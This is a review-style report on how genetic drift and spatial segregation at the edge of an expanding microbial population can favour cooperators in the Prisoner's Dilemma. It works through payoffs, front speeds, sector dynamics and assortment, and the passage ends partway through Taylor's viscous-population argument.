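# Spatial segregation and the evolution of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma during range expansion

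## The Prisoner's Dilemma in a population that is spreading

Cooperation is a long-standing problem in evolutionary biology because natural selection seems to work against it. A cooperator gives up some of its own reproduction to help those around it. A defector receives this help without giving any, so it should leave more offspring than the cooperators it lives beside. Yet cooperation is common. Some yeast cells feed their neighbours by secreting enzymes, for example, and some animals hunt in groups. One proposed explanation is range expansion, the spread of a population into new territory. At the leading edge, cooperators and defectors can separate by chance into local clusters. Clusters of cooperators grow faster than clusters of defectors and may take over more and more of the edge, even though a single cooperator leaves fewer offspring than a defector next to it.

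Biologists usually pose the problem of cooperation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game that Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton made central to the subject in 1981. Most of the theory that followed dealt with stationary populations, and the work on expansion is more recent. In 2007 Oskar Hallatschek and collaborators placed a drop containing two equally fit, differently coloured strains of microbe on a dish, and the colony separated into single-coloured wedges as it grew outwards. According to Quanta Magazine's *On the Microbial Frontier, Cooperation Thrives*, Kevin Foster's group first suggested that expansion might favour cooperation in 2010, based on a computer model, and two groups then reported experiments with yeast in the spring of 2013.

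### Payoffs under random mixing

Four payoffs define the game. When two cooperators meet, each receives R, the reward. When two defectors meet, each receives P, the punishment. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff.

| | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a cooperator | R | S |
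| Payoff to a defector | T | P |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. But because R exceeds P, two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. In the evolutionary version, an organism inherits its strategy rather than choosing it, and the payoff contributes to its rate of reproduction.

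The donation form, a common special case, has only two parameters. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*). Then R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. A player who defects instead of cooperating gains c, whether its partner cooperates or defects.

Now put many such players into one well-mixed population, meaning that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let f be the share of cooperators. Any individual, of either type, meets a cooperator with probability f, so the average payoffs are

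W_C = fR + (1 − f)S for cooperators, and

W_D = fT + (1 − f)P for defectors.

The defectors' lead is W_D − W_C = f(T − R) + (1 − f)(P − S). Both brackets are positive in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the lead is positive at every f; in the donation form it is simply c. The replicator equation, the standard rule by which a type spreads in proportion to its advantage over the population average, then gives

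df/dt = f(1 − f)(W_C − W_D),

which is negative whenever both types are present. Cooperators decline from any starting share, and mutual defection is the only stable end point.

The derivation depends on the assumption that the same f appears in both payoffs. If cooperators met cooperators more often than defectors did, W_C and W_D would contain different probabilities, and the sign of the difference would no longer follow from the ranking of the payoffs. Every explanation of cooperation in this game has to break this assumption. Doebeli and Hauert give the general condition that cooperators must receive cooperative acts more often than the population average would predict.

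### A worked example, and two meanings of fitness

*The evolution of cooperation* (Wang and Harrison, 2022) uses growth rates of R = 0.3, S = 0, T = 0.5 and P = 0.1 per hour in a lattice simulation. With these values, cooperators grow at 0.3f and defectors at 0.1 + 0.4f, where f is the cooperators' share of the population. The mean growth rate, weighted by each type's share, is 0.1 + 0.3f − 0.1f².

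| Share of cooperators, f | Cooperators' growth rate | Defectors' growth rate | Mean growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

(In the rows for 0 and 1 the absent type has the rate that a lone newcomer would have.)

Defectors grow faster than cooperators in every row, by 0.1 + 0.1f. The difference is largest where cooperators are most common, because there is more to exploit. This differs slightly from the donation form, in which the difference would be constant. Under the replicator equation, cooperators starting at half the population fall to 1% in about 41 hours. Over the same period, the population's growth rate (last column) falls from 0.225 to just above 0.1. Selection therefore slows the growth of the population as a whole, even though defectors always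 grow faster than the cooperators around them.

Defectors have higher *relative fitness*, or growth compared with their immediate competitors, at every f. But a population of cooperators alone has higher *absolute fitness*, or growth rate, than a population of defectors alone. The cooperators grow at 0.3 per hour and double in 2.3 hours, while the defectors grow at 0.1 per hour and double in 6.9 hours. Given unlimited room for a day, the cooperators would multiply about 1,300-fold and the defectors 11-fold.

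When cooperators and defectors share food and space in one flask, their final shares depend on relative fitness alone, and cooperators gain nothing from the fact that the flask would have filled sooner without defectors. If the two populations instead grow in separate flasks, or in separate stretches of open ground, absolute fitness determines which grows or spreads further.

The payoff ranking guarantees that a pure population of cooperators outgrows a pure population of defectors, but not that mean growth rises all the way as f goes from 0 to 1. Mean growth is still rising as f approaches 1 only if 2R exceeds T + S, as it does here (0.6 against 0.5). If the temptation T were large enough to push T + S above 2R, some mixture would outgrow pure cooperators, and the case for cooperation at an expanding edge would be weaker.

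### The snowdrift game

In some of the best-known experiments on cooperation and expansion, the organisms play a different game, called the snowdrift game. Cooperation yields a benefit b that the cooperator shares in, and two cooperators split the cost c. The usual story has two drivers stuck behind a drift, either of whom can clear the road for both. In Doebeli and Hauert's notation, R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. Defecting is still the better reply to a cooperator, but cooperating is now the better reply to a defector because S exceeds P, meaning that a driver does better to dig alone than to stay stuck.

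Under random mixing, that one reversal means each type does better than the other when it is rare. Neither can eliminate the other, so the survival of cooperators needs no special explanation. The proportion of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), which is two thirds when b = 1 and c = 0.5. A dilemma remains, because the average payoff at that point (also two thirds) is below the 0.75 that everyone would receive if all cooperated.

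Korolev (2012), in *The fate of cooperation during range expansions*, distinguishes the snowdrift game from the Prisoner's Dilemma by a single number, the share of defectors at which selection is balanced. If this number is between 0 and 1, the game is a snowdrift game. If it is above 1, the population can never reach that balance, so defectors increase until no cooperators remain, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Korolev also lets the number vary with population density, so the same species can play a game that is harsher on cooperators in the crowded interior than at the sparse edge.

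Baker's yeast shows how easily the two games can be confused. Cooperating cells secrete an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* reports that only about 1% of the product stays with the cell that made it, while the rest diffuses to nearby cells. When cooperators are scarce, there is so little sugar that the 1% a cooperator keeps can outweigh the burden of making the enzyme. In well-mixed culture, cooperators and defectors usually converge on a stable mixture, even though their interaction looks like a textbook Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of the two expansion experiments of 2013, by Jeff Gore's group at MIT, the defectors depended on cooperators for food.

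Van Dyken, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation*, give two reasons why a snowdrift system is a poor test of whether expansion can rescue cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first is that rare cooperators have an advantage in a snowdrift system even before expansion. The second is that defectors who starve on their own cannot settle empty ground, so cooperators may come to dominate the edge because they are better colonists, a trait that expansion is already known to favour. They therefore chose experimental conditions in which defector strains could grow alone, though slowly, and in which the cooperators' share fell in mixed culture, whatever it was at the start. Results from snowdrift systems are still relevant to how fronts move, but they are weaker evidence that expansion can save a cooperator that would otherwise die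 out.

### How a population spreads

Range expansions are common. Korolev's examples include the return of species to temperate latitudes between ice ages and the spread of the Asian long-horned beetle through North American forests. In the laboratory, a colony of microbes expands its range as it grows across a dish. The *frontier* is the leading edge of the expanding population, where most successful reproduction takes place. Newly settled ground fills with the offspring of the few individuals who happened to be near the edge. This effect is extreme in colonies of microbes that cannot move by themselves, because cells behind the frontier stop dividing once they are too crowded and so leave no descendants further out.

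A single well-mixed population is the wrong model for one that is spreading, so the usual replacement confines random mixing to small places. *Genetic Demixing and Evolutionary Forces in the One-Dimensional Stepping Stone Model* (Korolev, Avlund and colleagues, 2009) uses a scheme that Motoo Kimura and George Weiss introduced in 1964. Space is a lattice, a regular grid of sites. Each site holds a *deme*, a small, well-mixed local population, and migrants move only between neighbouring demes. The payoff formulas above still apply, with f now standing for the share of cooperators in one deme. Selection therefore still favours defectors in any deme that contains both types, however the surrounding demes are arranged.

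What the lattice adds is empty sites to fill, and a speed at which a population fills them. The simplest description of an advancing front is an equation for the population density n at position x and time t:

∂n/∂t = D ∂²n/∂x² + Wn(1 − n/K).

The left-hand term on the right side is dispersal. D, the diffusion constant, measures how quickly individuals scatter, in units of area per time; on a lattice it grows with the migration rate and with the square of the distance between sites. The other term is logistic growth. W is the growth rate per individual when the population is sparse, and growth slows to nothing as the density reaches K, the number that the habitat can support. A population that starts with a sharp edge settles into a front of constant shape, the Fisher wave, which moves at the speed

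v = 2√(DW).

The formula comes from the outermost tip of the front, where n is so small that crowding does not matter. If the density there falls off with distance as e^(−kx), the equation gives a speed of Dk + W/k, which depends on how steep the tail is. The speed is lowest at k = √(W/D), where it equals 2√(DW), and a front that began with a sharp edge approaches that minimum. This speed does not depend on K, so a habitat that supports denser populations does not fill any faster.

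For a mixture of types, Van Dyken and colleagues set W to the mean growth rate at the front, so the speed of expansion depends on absolute fitness. If D is the same for everyone, speed is proportional to the square root of W. In the worked example, pure cooperators (W = 0.3) grow three times as fast as pure defectors (W = 0.1) but advance only about 1.73 times as fast. An even mixture (W = 0.225) at first advances 1.5 times as fast as pure defectors, but it slows over time because selection within its demes keeps lowering W.

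The formula 2√(DW) holds when individuals grow fastest at low density, which may not be true of cooperators. Organisms that live off a shared product may grow poorly until enough of them are together, which ecologists call an Allee effect. Birzu, Hallatschek and Korolev (2017), in *Neither pulled nor pushed*, add this effect by multiplying logistic growth by 1 + Bn/K, where B is the strength of cooperative growth. The speed does not change until B exceeds 2. Above that, the crowded part of the front pushes the tip forward, and the wave moves faster than 2√(DW), where W is still the growth rate at low density. Chance also affects the speed, because the tip consists of a few individuals rather than a smooth density. So 2√(DW) is best treated as a baseline for comparing two fronts.

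### The argument in four premises

Defectors outcompete cooperators in every mixed deme, but populations made up only of cooperators spread faster. Expansion favours cooperation only if the faster spread outweighs the local losses. The argument that it does has four premises.

1. **The frontier demixes although selection favours defectors.** *Demixing* is the separation of an initially mixed frontier into stretches that each hold a single type. García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred (2024), in *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers*, note that random fluctuations among the pioneers of a bacterial colony produce it even between strains with no difference in fitness. Cooperators have a harder task. Chance must hand them whole stretches of frontier before selection removes them from the mixture.

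2. **Demixing makes cooperators meet mostly cooperators.** Their payoff then moves from 0.3f towards 0.3, while defectors, left with one another, fall towards 0.1. How far the payoffs move depends on how much migration still carries individuals across the boundaries.

3. **Cooperator sectors advance faster.** A *sector* is the single-type region that a demixed stretch of frontier leaves behind it as it advances. In the donation form, with b and c as additions to a common baseline growth rate, Van Dyken and colleagues find that this premise holds whenever b exceeds c.

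4. **Boundaries between sectors move in the cooperators' favour.** Being ahead is of no use to cooperators unless it also wins them frontier from their neighbours, and at the boundary itself defectors still have cooperators within reach to exploit. This premise also needs a frontier with some width: along a single line of demes there is no neighbouring sector to overtake.

A higher cost of cooperation, c, makes cooperators less likely to survive long enough to form sectors and reduces the speed advantage of the sectors that do form. Van Dyken and colleagues derived the speeds but did not determine the exact range of costs and benefits over which the cooperators' faster advance outweighs selection within demes.

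## How chance separates cooperators and defectors at a frontier

Selection within mixed demes favours defectors, so cooperators can take over a stretch of the frontier only by chance. They can do so through *genetic drift*, the random change in the share of each type, which is strongest where few individuals reproduce, as at the edge of an expanding population. Drift is easiest to follow when the two types are equally fit, so this report starts with that case and adds cooperators' fitness disadvantage later.

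### Few founders, over and over

Suppose N individuals settle a patch of new ground, and their offspring supply the N founders of the next patch out. Some founders happen to leave several descendants and others leave none. Biologists call this narrowing of ancestry a bottleneck, and an expanding population goes through one at every step.

A convenient measure of how mixed a patch remains is its local diversity H, the probability that two individuals drawn at random from it belong to different types. H is 0.5 in an even mixture and 0 once one type has disappeared. Two members of a new generation have the same parent with probability 1/N, and then they must be of the same type. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the previous generation did. After t generations, then,

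H(t) = H(0)(1 − 1/N)^t.

After 20 generations, about 12% of the original diversity remains with ten founders (0.9^20), compared with 98% with a thousand. The formula assumes that a whole generation reproduces at once. Korolev and colleagues use the Moran model, in which individuals reproduce and die one at a time. Diversity in that model decays at a rate of 2/N per generation, so only about 2% would remain with ten founders.

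The 12% is an average over many patches, most of which hold a single type by then. Because the types are equally fit, an even mixture is equally likely to become all cooperators or all defectors. Drift therefore separates the two types in space without changing the expected share of cooperators.

### The coloured colonies

The 2007 experiment with coloured microbes showed this sorting in a population so large that drift would hardly matter if the cells were mixed in a shaken flask. In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2008) describe mixing two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that were identical except for their fluorescent protein, which was cyan in one and yellow in the other. They placed a droplet of about a million cells on nutrient agar and photographed the colony for four days. The cells could not swim, so the colony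 spread only by growing.

The area under the original droplet stayed finely speckled with both colours. Outside it, the colours soon separated into many thin streaks, most of which died out as the colony grew, leaving a few broad sectors at the final edge. In another colony, which started with 95% yellow cells and 5% cyan, two cyan patches still grew into sectors that reached the edge. Cells taken from the sectors grew neither significantly better nor worse than the ancestral strain, so fitness differences do not explain the pattern.

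A colony of millions of cells has the genetic drift of a much smaller population because only cells in a thin growing layer at its edge can pass their genes to the ground further out. The colony's edge advanced at 0.013 µm per second and the cells doubled every 90 minutes, which puts the width of this layer at about 70 µm. The review *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* gives smaller estimates of 30 µm for *E. coli* and 15 µm for another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, when nutrients are poor.

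Behind the growing layer, the pattern of colours hardly changed. Brezin, Shaffer and Korolev (2026), in *Transition from traveling fronts to diffusion-limited growth in expanding populations*, attribute this to the scarcity of nutrients in the interior. Cells in a dense colony change places only when growth pushes them around, and growth requires nutrients. Boundaries between sectors can therefore shift only at the edge, and the pattern left behind shows which type occupied each part of the frontier at each moment.

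The same link between growth and movement affects the speeds in the previous section. If the diffusion constant D rises in proportion to the growth rate W, then the expansion speed, 2√(DW), is proportional to W rather than to its square root. Brezin and colleagues cite competition experiments in which expansion speeds were proportional to growth rates. In such a colony, the cooperators in the worked example would advance three times as fast as the defectors, instead of 1.73 times.

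Baker's yeast separated into sectors as *E. coli* did, but more sectors survived and their boundaries were straighter. Demixing therefore does not seem to be peculiar to one microbe. But the strains were neutral, so the experiment establishes only half of the first premise. It does not show whether demixing would still occur if one colour had a disadvantage in every mixed patch.

### A line of demes

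The ten founders above lived in isolation, but real neighbours exchange migrants. Because only a thin band reproduces, theorists treat the frontier as a single line of demes along the edge, with each generation representing one step of the advance. Each deme holds N individuals and exchanges a fraction m of them with its two neighbours every generation. This migration keeps reintroducing types that demes have lost.

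For equally fit types, Korolev and colleagues find that local diversity at long times falls as

H(t) ≈ H(0)√(τ/t), where τ = 8D_s/(πD_g²).

Here D_s measures how fast individuals spread along the frontier, and D_g, which is proportional to 1/N, measures the strength of drift. In lattice terms, τ is mN²/π generations, or about 320 generations with 100 individuals per deme and a tenth of them exchanged each generation. Doubling N quadruples τ, whereas in an isolated deme it only doubles the time to lose diversity. Local diversity at the frontier also follows a much slower decay curve than in an isolated deme, taking about 100τ to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

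The decay is slow because drift cannot change the composition of a stretch that already holds a single type. Once such stretches have formed, change happens only at the boundaries between them, which wander sideways at random as the frontier advances. When two boundaries meet, the stretch between them loses contact with the frontier. If there are only two types, the stretches on either side are of the same type, so they merge and both boundaries vanish.

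*Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) models the boundaries in this second stage as random walkers that annihilate on contact. A random walker typically covers a distance proportional to the square root of the time, so surviving boundaries must be at least about that far apart, and their number falls as 1/√t. On a straight frontier of length L, one type takes over completely after an advance of the order of L²/D_X, where D_X measures how much a boundary wanders per unit of advance. Both types therefore persist only temporarily, although this may be a very long time if the frontier is long.

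### Why boundaries wander faster on a rough front

Real boundaries deviate somewhat from an ordinary random walk. Hallatschek and colleagues traced 92 boundaries from 12 *E. coli* colonies and measured how far each strayed from a straight line. The mean squared displacement grew as the path length raised to the power 1.31 ± 0.1, faster than the linear growth expected for a random walk.

The cause is the uneven edge of the colony. Each part of the edge grows outwards at right angles to itself, so where the edge is tilted, it carries a boundary sideways as well as forwards. Eraso and Kardar (2026), in *Competition at the front of expanding populations*, write this as

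dx/dt = −v₀ ∂h/∂x,

where x is the position of the boundary along the frontier, h is how far the frontier has advanced at that point, and v₀ is its mean speed. The minus sign means that boundaries slide away from the bulges and towards the dips.

Wide bulges last a long time, so their sideways pushes on a boundary don't cancel out as the steps of an ordinary random walk would. In the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang equation, the standard model of a randomly growing surface, a bulge of width ℓ has a height of about √ℓ and a slope of about 1/√ℓ, and it lasts for a time of about ℓ^(3/2) (leaving out constants). After a time t, the relevant bulges have widths of about t^(2/3) and slopes of about t^(−1/3). A boundary that slides down such a slope throughout that time moves about t × t^(−1/3) = t^(2/3). The mean squared displacement therefore grows as t^(4/3), and the exponent 4/3 is well within the error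 of the measured 1.31.

Boundaries that wander further also meet sooner. In the simulations of Korolev and colleagues, the number of boundaries fell as t^(−2/3) on a rough front and as t^(−1/2) on a flat one. Over a thousandfold increase in time, the number therefore falls 100-fold on a rough front and about 32-fold on a flat one. Roughness thus leaves fewer, wider sectors, and on a front that is straight overall, one type takes over completely sooner.

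### Why a circular front keeps its sectors

As a colony grows outward from a droplet, its circumference lengthens and carries neighbouring sector boundaries apart at a speed proportional to the distance between them. Early on, the random wandering of the boundaries is the stronger effect, and many sectors disappear when their boundaries meet. Later, the stretching outpaces the wandering and the boundaries stop meeting.

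Hallatschek and Nelson show this by measuring sectors as angles. A sideways step of a given length covers a smaller angle on a larger circle. Starting from radius r₀, the variance in the angle between two boundaries is

4D_X(1/r₀ − 1/r),

which approaches 4D_X/r₀ however large the colony becomes. On a straight front, the corresponding variance grows without limit. For an even mixture of two equally fit types, the circular colony ends with an average of √(πr₀/(2D_X)) sectors. Starting from a droplet four times as wide would therefore double the final number. On a rough front the number grows only as about the cube root of r₀, so the droplet would have to be eight times as wide.

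The surviving sectors descend from very few founders. Korolev and colleagues discuss an *E. coli* colony that grew from some 20,000 founding cells and had about 20 sectors at its edge. They estimate that about 40 of those cells were ancestors of the sectors, since neighbouring families often had the same colour by chance and looked like a single sector. For cooperators, early chance can therefore have lasting effects on a circular frontier. A family that survives the first stage may keep its sector indefinitely, unless fitter neighbours squeeze it out.

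### Surfing, and the cost of cooperating

A rare variant can also rise to high frequency by staying at the advancing frontier, which geneticists call *gene surfing*. The review *Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a chance increase caused by repeated founder effects. Pioneers reproduce without crowding, and their offspring start close to the edge, so the offspring have a good chance of becoming pioneers too. The minority sectors in the 95:5 colony are an example.

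Successive founder events reduce the number of individuals that effectively contribute to the next generation, and *Towards an improved understanding of molecular evolution* (2019) describes how this weakens selection enough for harmful variants to surf, not just neutral ones. *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions* (2013) attributes the effect to the combination of low density and fast growth at the front. The surfing of harmful variants is relevant to cooperation because a cooperator in a mixed deme also reproduces less than its neighbours.

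Let c now stand for the cost of cooperating as a fraction of average reproduction per generation, and suppose it is the same whatever the mixture of cooperators and defectors. In a single well-mixed deme of N individuals, the outcome depends on N × c. With c = 0.1, this product is 5 in a full deme of 50, where selection dominates, and 0.5 among five founders, where drift dominates. Korolev and colleagues give the standard formula for the probability that one type takes over in the Moran model. For an even starting mixture, the cooperators' probability is 1/(1 + e^(Nc/2)).

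| Individuals in the deme, N | N × c, with c = 0.1 | Chance that cooperators take over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 | 38% |
| 50 | 5 | 8% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.7% |

These numbers are illustrative and do not model any particular colony. Selection continues to act on the mixture as five founders multiply to fill their deme, so the true odds would lie somewhere between the rows. A larger cost of cooperation makes the odds much worse for cooperators. With the growth rates of the worked example, defectors in an even mixture grow faster than cooperators by 0.15 per hour, against an average growth rate of 0.225 per hour. This puts cooperators at a disadvantage of about two thirds per generation, which gives a product of 3.3 even with five founders. Cooperators with such payoffs would need extreme bottlenecks or a great many attempts along a long frontier.

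On a line of demes linked by migration, cooperators need single-type stretches to form before selection removes them from the mixture. Selection takes about 1/c generations, while the demixing time grows with the square of N. Korolev and colleagues compare these effects using the ratio sD_s/D_g², where s is the strength of selection. When this ratio is far above 1, the favoured type wins everywhere before any pattern appears. On the lattice, the ratio is cmN²/8. With c and m both at 0.1, it is about 3 for demes of 50 and about 0.03 for demes of five, though the second figure is rough because the theory assumes large demes. Migration works against the cooperators here because migrants re-create mixtures in which selection can act again.

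If the stretches form in time, they slow selection, because defectors gain from cooperators only near the boundaries. In a well-mixed population, the losing type disappears at a rate proportional to s. Korolev and colleagues find that the rate on a segregated frontier is proportional to s², provided that selection is weak compared with drift. Halving s would then quarter the rate of loss instead of halving it.

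Hallatschek and Nelson conclude that an isolated sector of a harmful mutation eventually disappears from a two-dimensional front, because the neighbouring sectors advance faster and close in from both sides. A cooperator sector may widen instead, because it advances faster than its defector neighbours. Drift therefore only has to keep cooperators at the front until such sectors form.

Eraso and Kardar find that a less fit type that would die out on a flat front can persist on an uneven one if it happens to start on a part that is already ahead. Their calculation leaves out chance events during growth. It also assigns each type a fixed growth rate instead of payoffs that depend on its neighbours, so it does not show that a head start would help cooperators in particular.

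### Density, migration and motility

Different types separate faster at sparse fronts. *A Quantitative Test of Population Genetics Using Spatio-Genetic Patterns in Bacterial Colonies* (2011) explains that a lower population density makes the bottlenecks more severe, so local diversity disappears sooner. Separation also depends on the depth of the growing layer. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* reviews simulations in which lineages separated into single-type towers in thin layers but stayed mixed in thick ones. Abundant nutrients and slower growth both thicken the layer. Conditions that benefit the whole colony may therefore make cooperators less likely to separate from defectors.

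Motile cells can cross a boundary between two types after it has formed. On a flat front without random fluctuations, a sharp boundary blurs, and its width grows as √t. But in *Genetic interfaces at the frontier of expanding microbial colonies*, Bauermann and Nelson (2025) simulated cells that moved at random throughout the colony and found that boundaries at the frontier stopped widening.

The uneven edge that makes boundaries wander and sectors disappear also keeps the remaining sectors distinct. Boundaries drift into the dips, where the bulges on either side grow towards each other and squeeze the mixed zone. For a dip of curvature b on a front advancing at speed v, the zone's width settles at √(2D/(vb)). When Bauermann and Nelson forced the front to stay flat, motile cells blurred the boundaries again.

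The width of the boundary between the two types at the frontier grew only with the logarithm of the number of individuals per deme. Going from 100 to 10,000 individuals would about double the width, whereas an earlier theory of flat fronts predicts a hundredfold increase. The width changed little whether the types were neutral, helped each other or harmed each other. But the simulations began with the types already on separate halves of the front, so they show that a boundary can survive motility but don't show that one would form from a mixture. The interactions were also symmetrical, unlike those in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

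Cooperation can weaken the drift that cooperators depend on. Hallatschek and Nelson, in *Gene surfing in expanding populations*, simulated a population advancing along a line of demes and labelled individuals by position to see whose descendants took over the front. They measured the strength of drift by the effective population size, which is the size of a well-mixed population that would lose diversity at the same rate. A tenfold increase in deme size raised the effective population size only two- to threefold, so drift can remain strong even where the front is fairly crowded.

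An Allee effect (poor growth at low density) sharply raised the effective population size at the frontier. The few individuals at the tip then reproduce too slowly to found the next stretch, so the founders come from the larger numbers behind them. When cooperators depend more on one another to grow, the frontier draws on more founders, and chance is less likely to separate cooperators from defectors.

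## What separation does to the payoffs

Cooperators lose under random mixing because cooperators and defectors meet a cooperator with the same probability, f. Once chance has sorted the frontier into single-type stretches, a cooperator is more likely than a defector to meet a cooperator. *Assortment*, written r, is the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator minus the probability that a defector's partner is a cooperator. It is 0 under random mixing and 1 under complete separation.

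### How much assortment cooperators need

Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, use a simple model that Alan Grafen introduced in 1979. Each individual interacts with its own type with probability r, and otherwise with a random member of the population. A cooperator therefore meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)f, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)f. The payoffs become

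W_C = R[r + (1 − r)f] + S(1 − r)(1 − f) and

W_D = T(1 − r)f + P[1 − (1 − r)f].

With the growth rates of the worked example (R = 0.3, S = 0, T = 0.5, P = 0.1), cooperators grow at 0.3(r + (1 − r)f) and defectors at 0.1 + 0.4(1 − r)f. The cooperators' lead is

W_C − W_D = 0.3r − 0.1 − 0.1(1 − r)f.

When cooperators are very rare, the last term vanishes and they spread if r exceeds 1/3. When they are nearly universal, f is close to 1 and they resist a few defectors only if r exceeds 1/2. If r is between 1/3 and 1/2, each type can invade the other, so both persist and f settles at (3r − 1)/(1 − r).

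| Assortment, r | Cooperators' growth rate at f = 0.5 | Defectors' growth rate at f = 0.5 | Where f settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |

In any Prisoner's Dilemma, rare cooperators spread if r exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), and common cooperators resist defectors if r exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). The second threshold is higher here because defectors gain most when cooperators are common. If R + P were greater than S + T, the order would be reversed, and for r between the thresholds, whichever type was already common would win.

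In a small population, either type can reach fixation by chance, so Cooney and colleagues compare the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors with the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. With the example's payoffs, their formula gives the cooperator the higher probability when r exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. This holds for any strength of selection, as long as fitness rises exponentially with payoff.

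### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

In the donation form of the game, where a cooperator pays c to give b, the two thresholds coincide. Cooperators earn b(r + (1 − r)f) − c and defectors earn b(1 − r)f, so the difference is rb − c at every f. Cooperation spreads when

rb > c,

which is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist William Hamilton, who published it in 1964. In his version r is genetic relatedness, meaning how much likelier the recipient of help is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes.

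Lion and Gandon (2009), in *Habitat saturation and the spatial evolutionary ecology of altruism*, show how assortment and relatedness are connected. Let f_CC be the share of neighbouring pairs in which both members are cooperators. A cooperator's neighbour is then a cooperator with probability f_CC/f, and a defector's neighbour with probability (f − f_CC)/(1 − f). Subtracting the second from the first gives

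r = (f_CC − f²)/(f − f²),

a standard measure of relatedness. The match is exact when every neighbouring site has an occupant. Where some are empty, Lion and Gandon multiply r by the chance that a neighbour is there at all.

This formula also relates r to local diversity H, which drift reduces. Since H = 2(f − f_CC), r equals 1 − H/(2f(1 − f)). If two equally fit types start in equal proportions in isolated patches, r therefore reaches 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t after t generations, where N is the number of founders per patch in each generation. With ten founders, r passes 1/3 after four generations and 1/2 after seven. With a thousand, it takes about 400 and 700 generations. Real cooperators are not equally fit, and would lose ground within their patches during this time.

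Common descent is only one source of assortment. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) argues that cooperators need to receive more help than defectors do, but that the helpers need not be relatives. In the model in *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (Kroumi, 2026), individuals mix freely, but cooperators mainly help those who resemble them. The distinction between helping relatives and helping similar individuals hardly matters at a microbial frontier, because cells inherit their type and their neighbours mostly descend from the same few founders.

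### The exploited edge of a sector

A sector with no defectors can still lose much of its benefit to defectors outside it. The value of r depends on how wide the sector is compared with the distance that help travels.

Suppose that cooperator and defector sectors of equal width w alternate along a frontier, with sharp boundaries, and that each individual interacts equally with everyone within a distance ℓ on either side. A cooperator in the middle of a wide sector meets only cooperators, but one right at the boundary meets defectors half the time. Averaged over the sector, a cooperator meets a defector with probability ℓ/(2w), and by symmetry a defector meets a cooperator equally often. Then

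r = 1 − ℓ/w, for w at least as large as ℓ.

When sectors are exactly as wide as the reach of the benefit, r = 0. Everyone's neighbourhood is then half cooperators, as in a random mixture, even though the frontier has demixed completely. In the worked example, cooperators need sectors 1.5 times as wide as the reach to spread when rare, and twice as wide to keep out rare defectors.

For microbes, the reach depends on the product. *Influence of cell–cell distance on the ecology and evolution of microbial communities* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to about 100 µm for secreted enzymes and siderophores (molecules that collect iron), and at 3 to 25 µm for amino acids that cells exchange. Sectors must be 200 µm wide for r to reach 1/2 if the reach is 100 µm, but the same width gives an r above 0.9 if the reach is 15 µm. The equal sharing assumed here is crude because a real product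 thins out with distance. *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* (2013) models diffusion explicitly, and in its model whether cooperation succeeds depends on how much of the product stays with its producer and the producer's neighbours.

An average r also leaves out large differences along the frontier. In the worked example, half the neighbours at the boundary are of each type. Defectors there grow as fast as cooperators deep inside their own sector and twice as fast as the cooperators across the boundary. Cooperators in the interior are safe from exploitation only as long as defectors stay out.

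### Relatives compete with one another

A more serious objection to relying on clusters is that defectors can grow faster than cooperators within every deme even when cooperators grow faster on average. Suppose half the demes hold 90% cooperators and the other half hold 10%. Defectors grow at 0.46 per hour and cooperators at 0.27 in the cooperator-rich demes, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 in the others. But 90% of cooperators live in the cooperator-rich demes and 90% of defectors live in the others, so cooperators average 0.246 per hour and defectors 0.172. Assortment is 0.64, well above both thresholds.

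If every deme can grow freely, the cooperators' overall share rises. But if each deme is full and must stay the same size, faster reproduction in cooperator-rich demes only leads to more deaths from crowding. Defectors increase their share in every deme, so without migration their overall share must rise too.

Taylor (1992) proved in *Altruism in viscous populations* that, in a simple case, migration makes no difference to this problem, even though it lets productive demes export their surplus. He was following up a computer simulation by David Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin in which individuals on a grid helped their neighbours and had offspring that settled nearby. Changing how far the offspring dispersed did not change how large the benefit had to be for helping to evolve.

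In Taylor's asexual version, each deme has N breeding places. A cooperator has c fewer offspring and provides b extra offspring to the deme, split equally among all N members including itself. The parents die, each offspring stays home with probability q or leaves for a distant deme, and the young in each deme compete for its N places. Selection is weak. Let r be the relatedness of the cooperator to a random offspring born in its deme, its own included. One cooperative act then has three effects, which Taylor weights by relatedness:

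- The cooperator loses c offspring of its own, which counts as −c.
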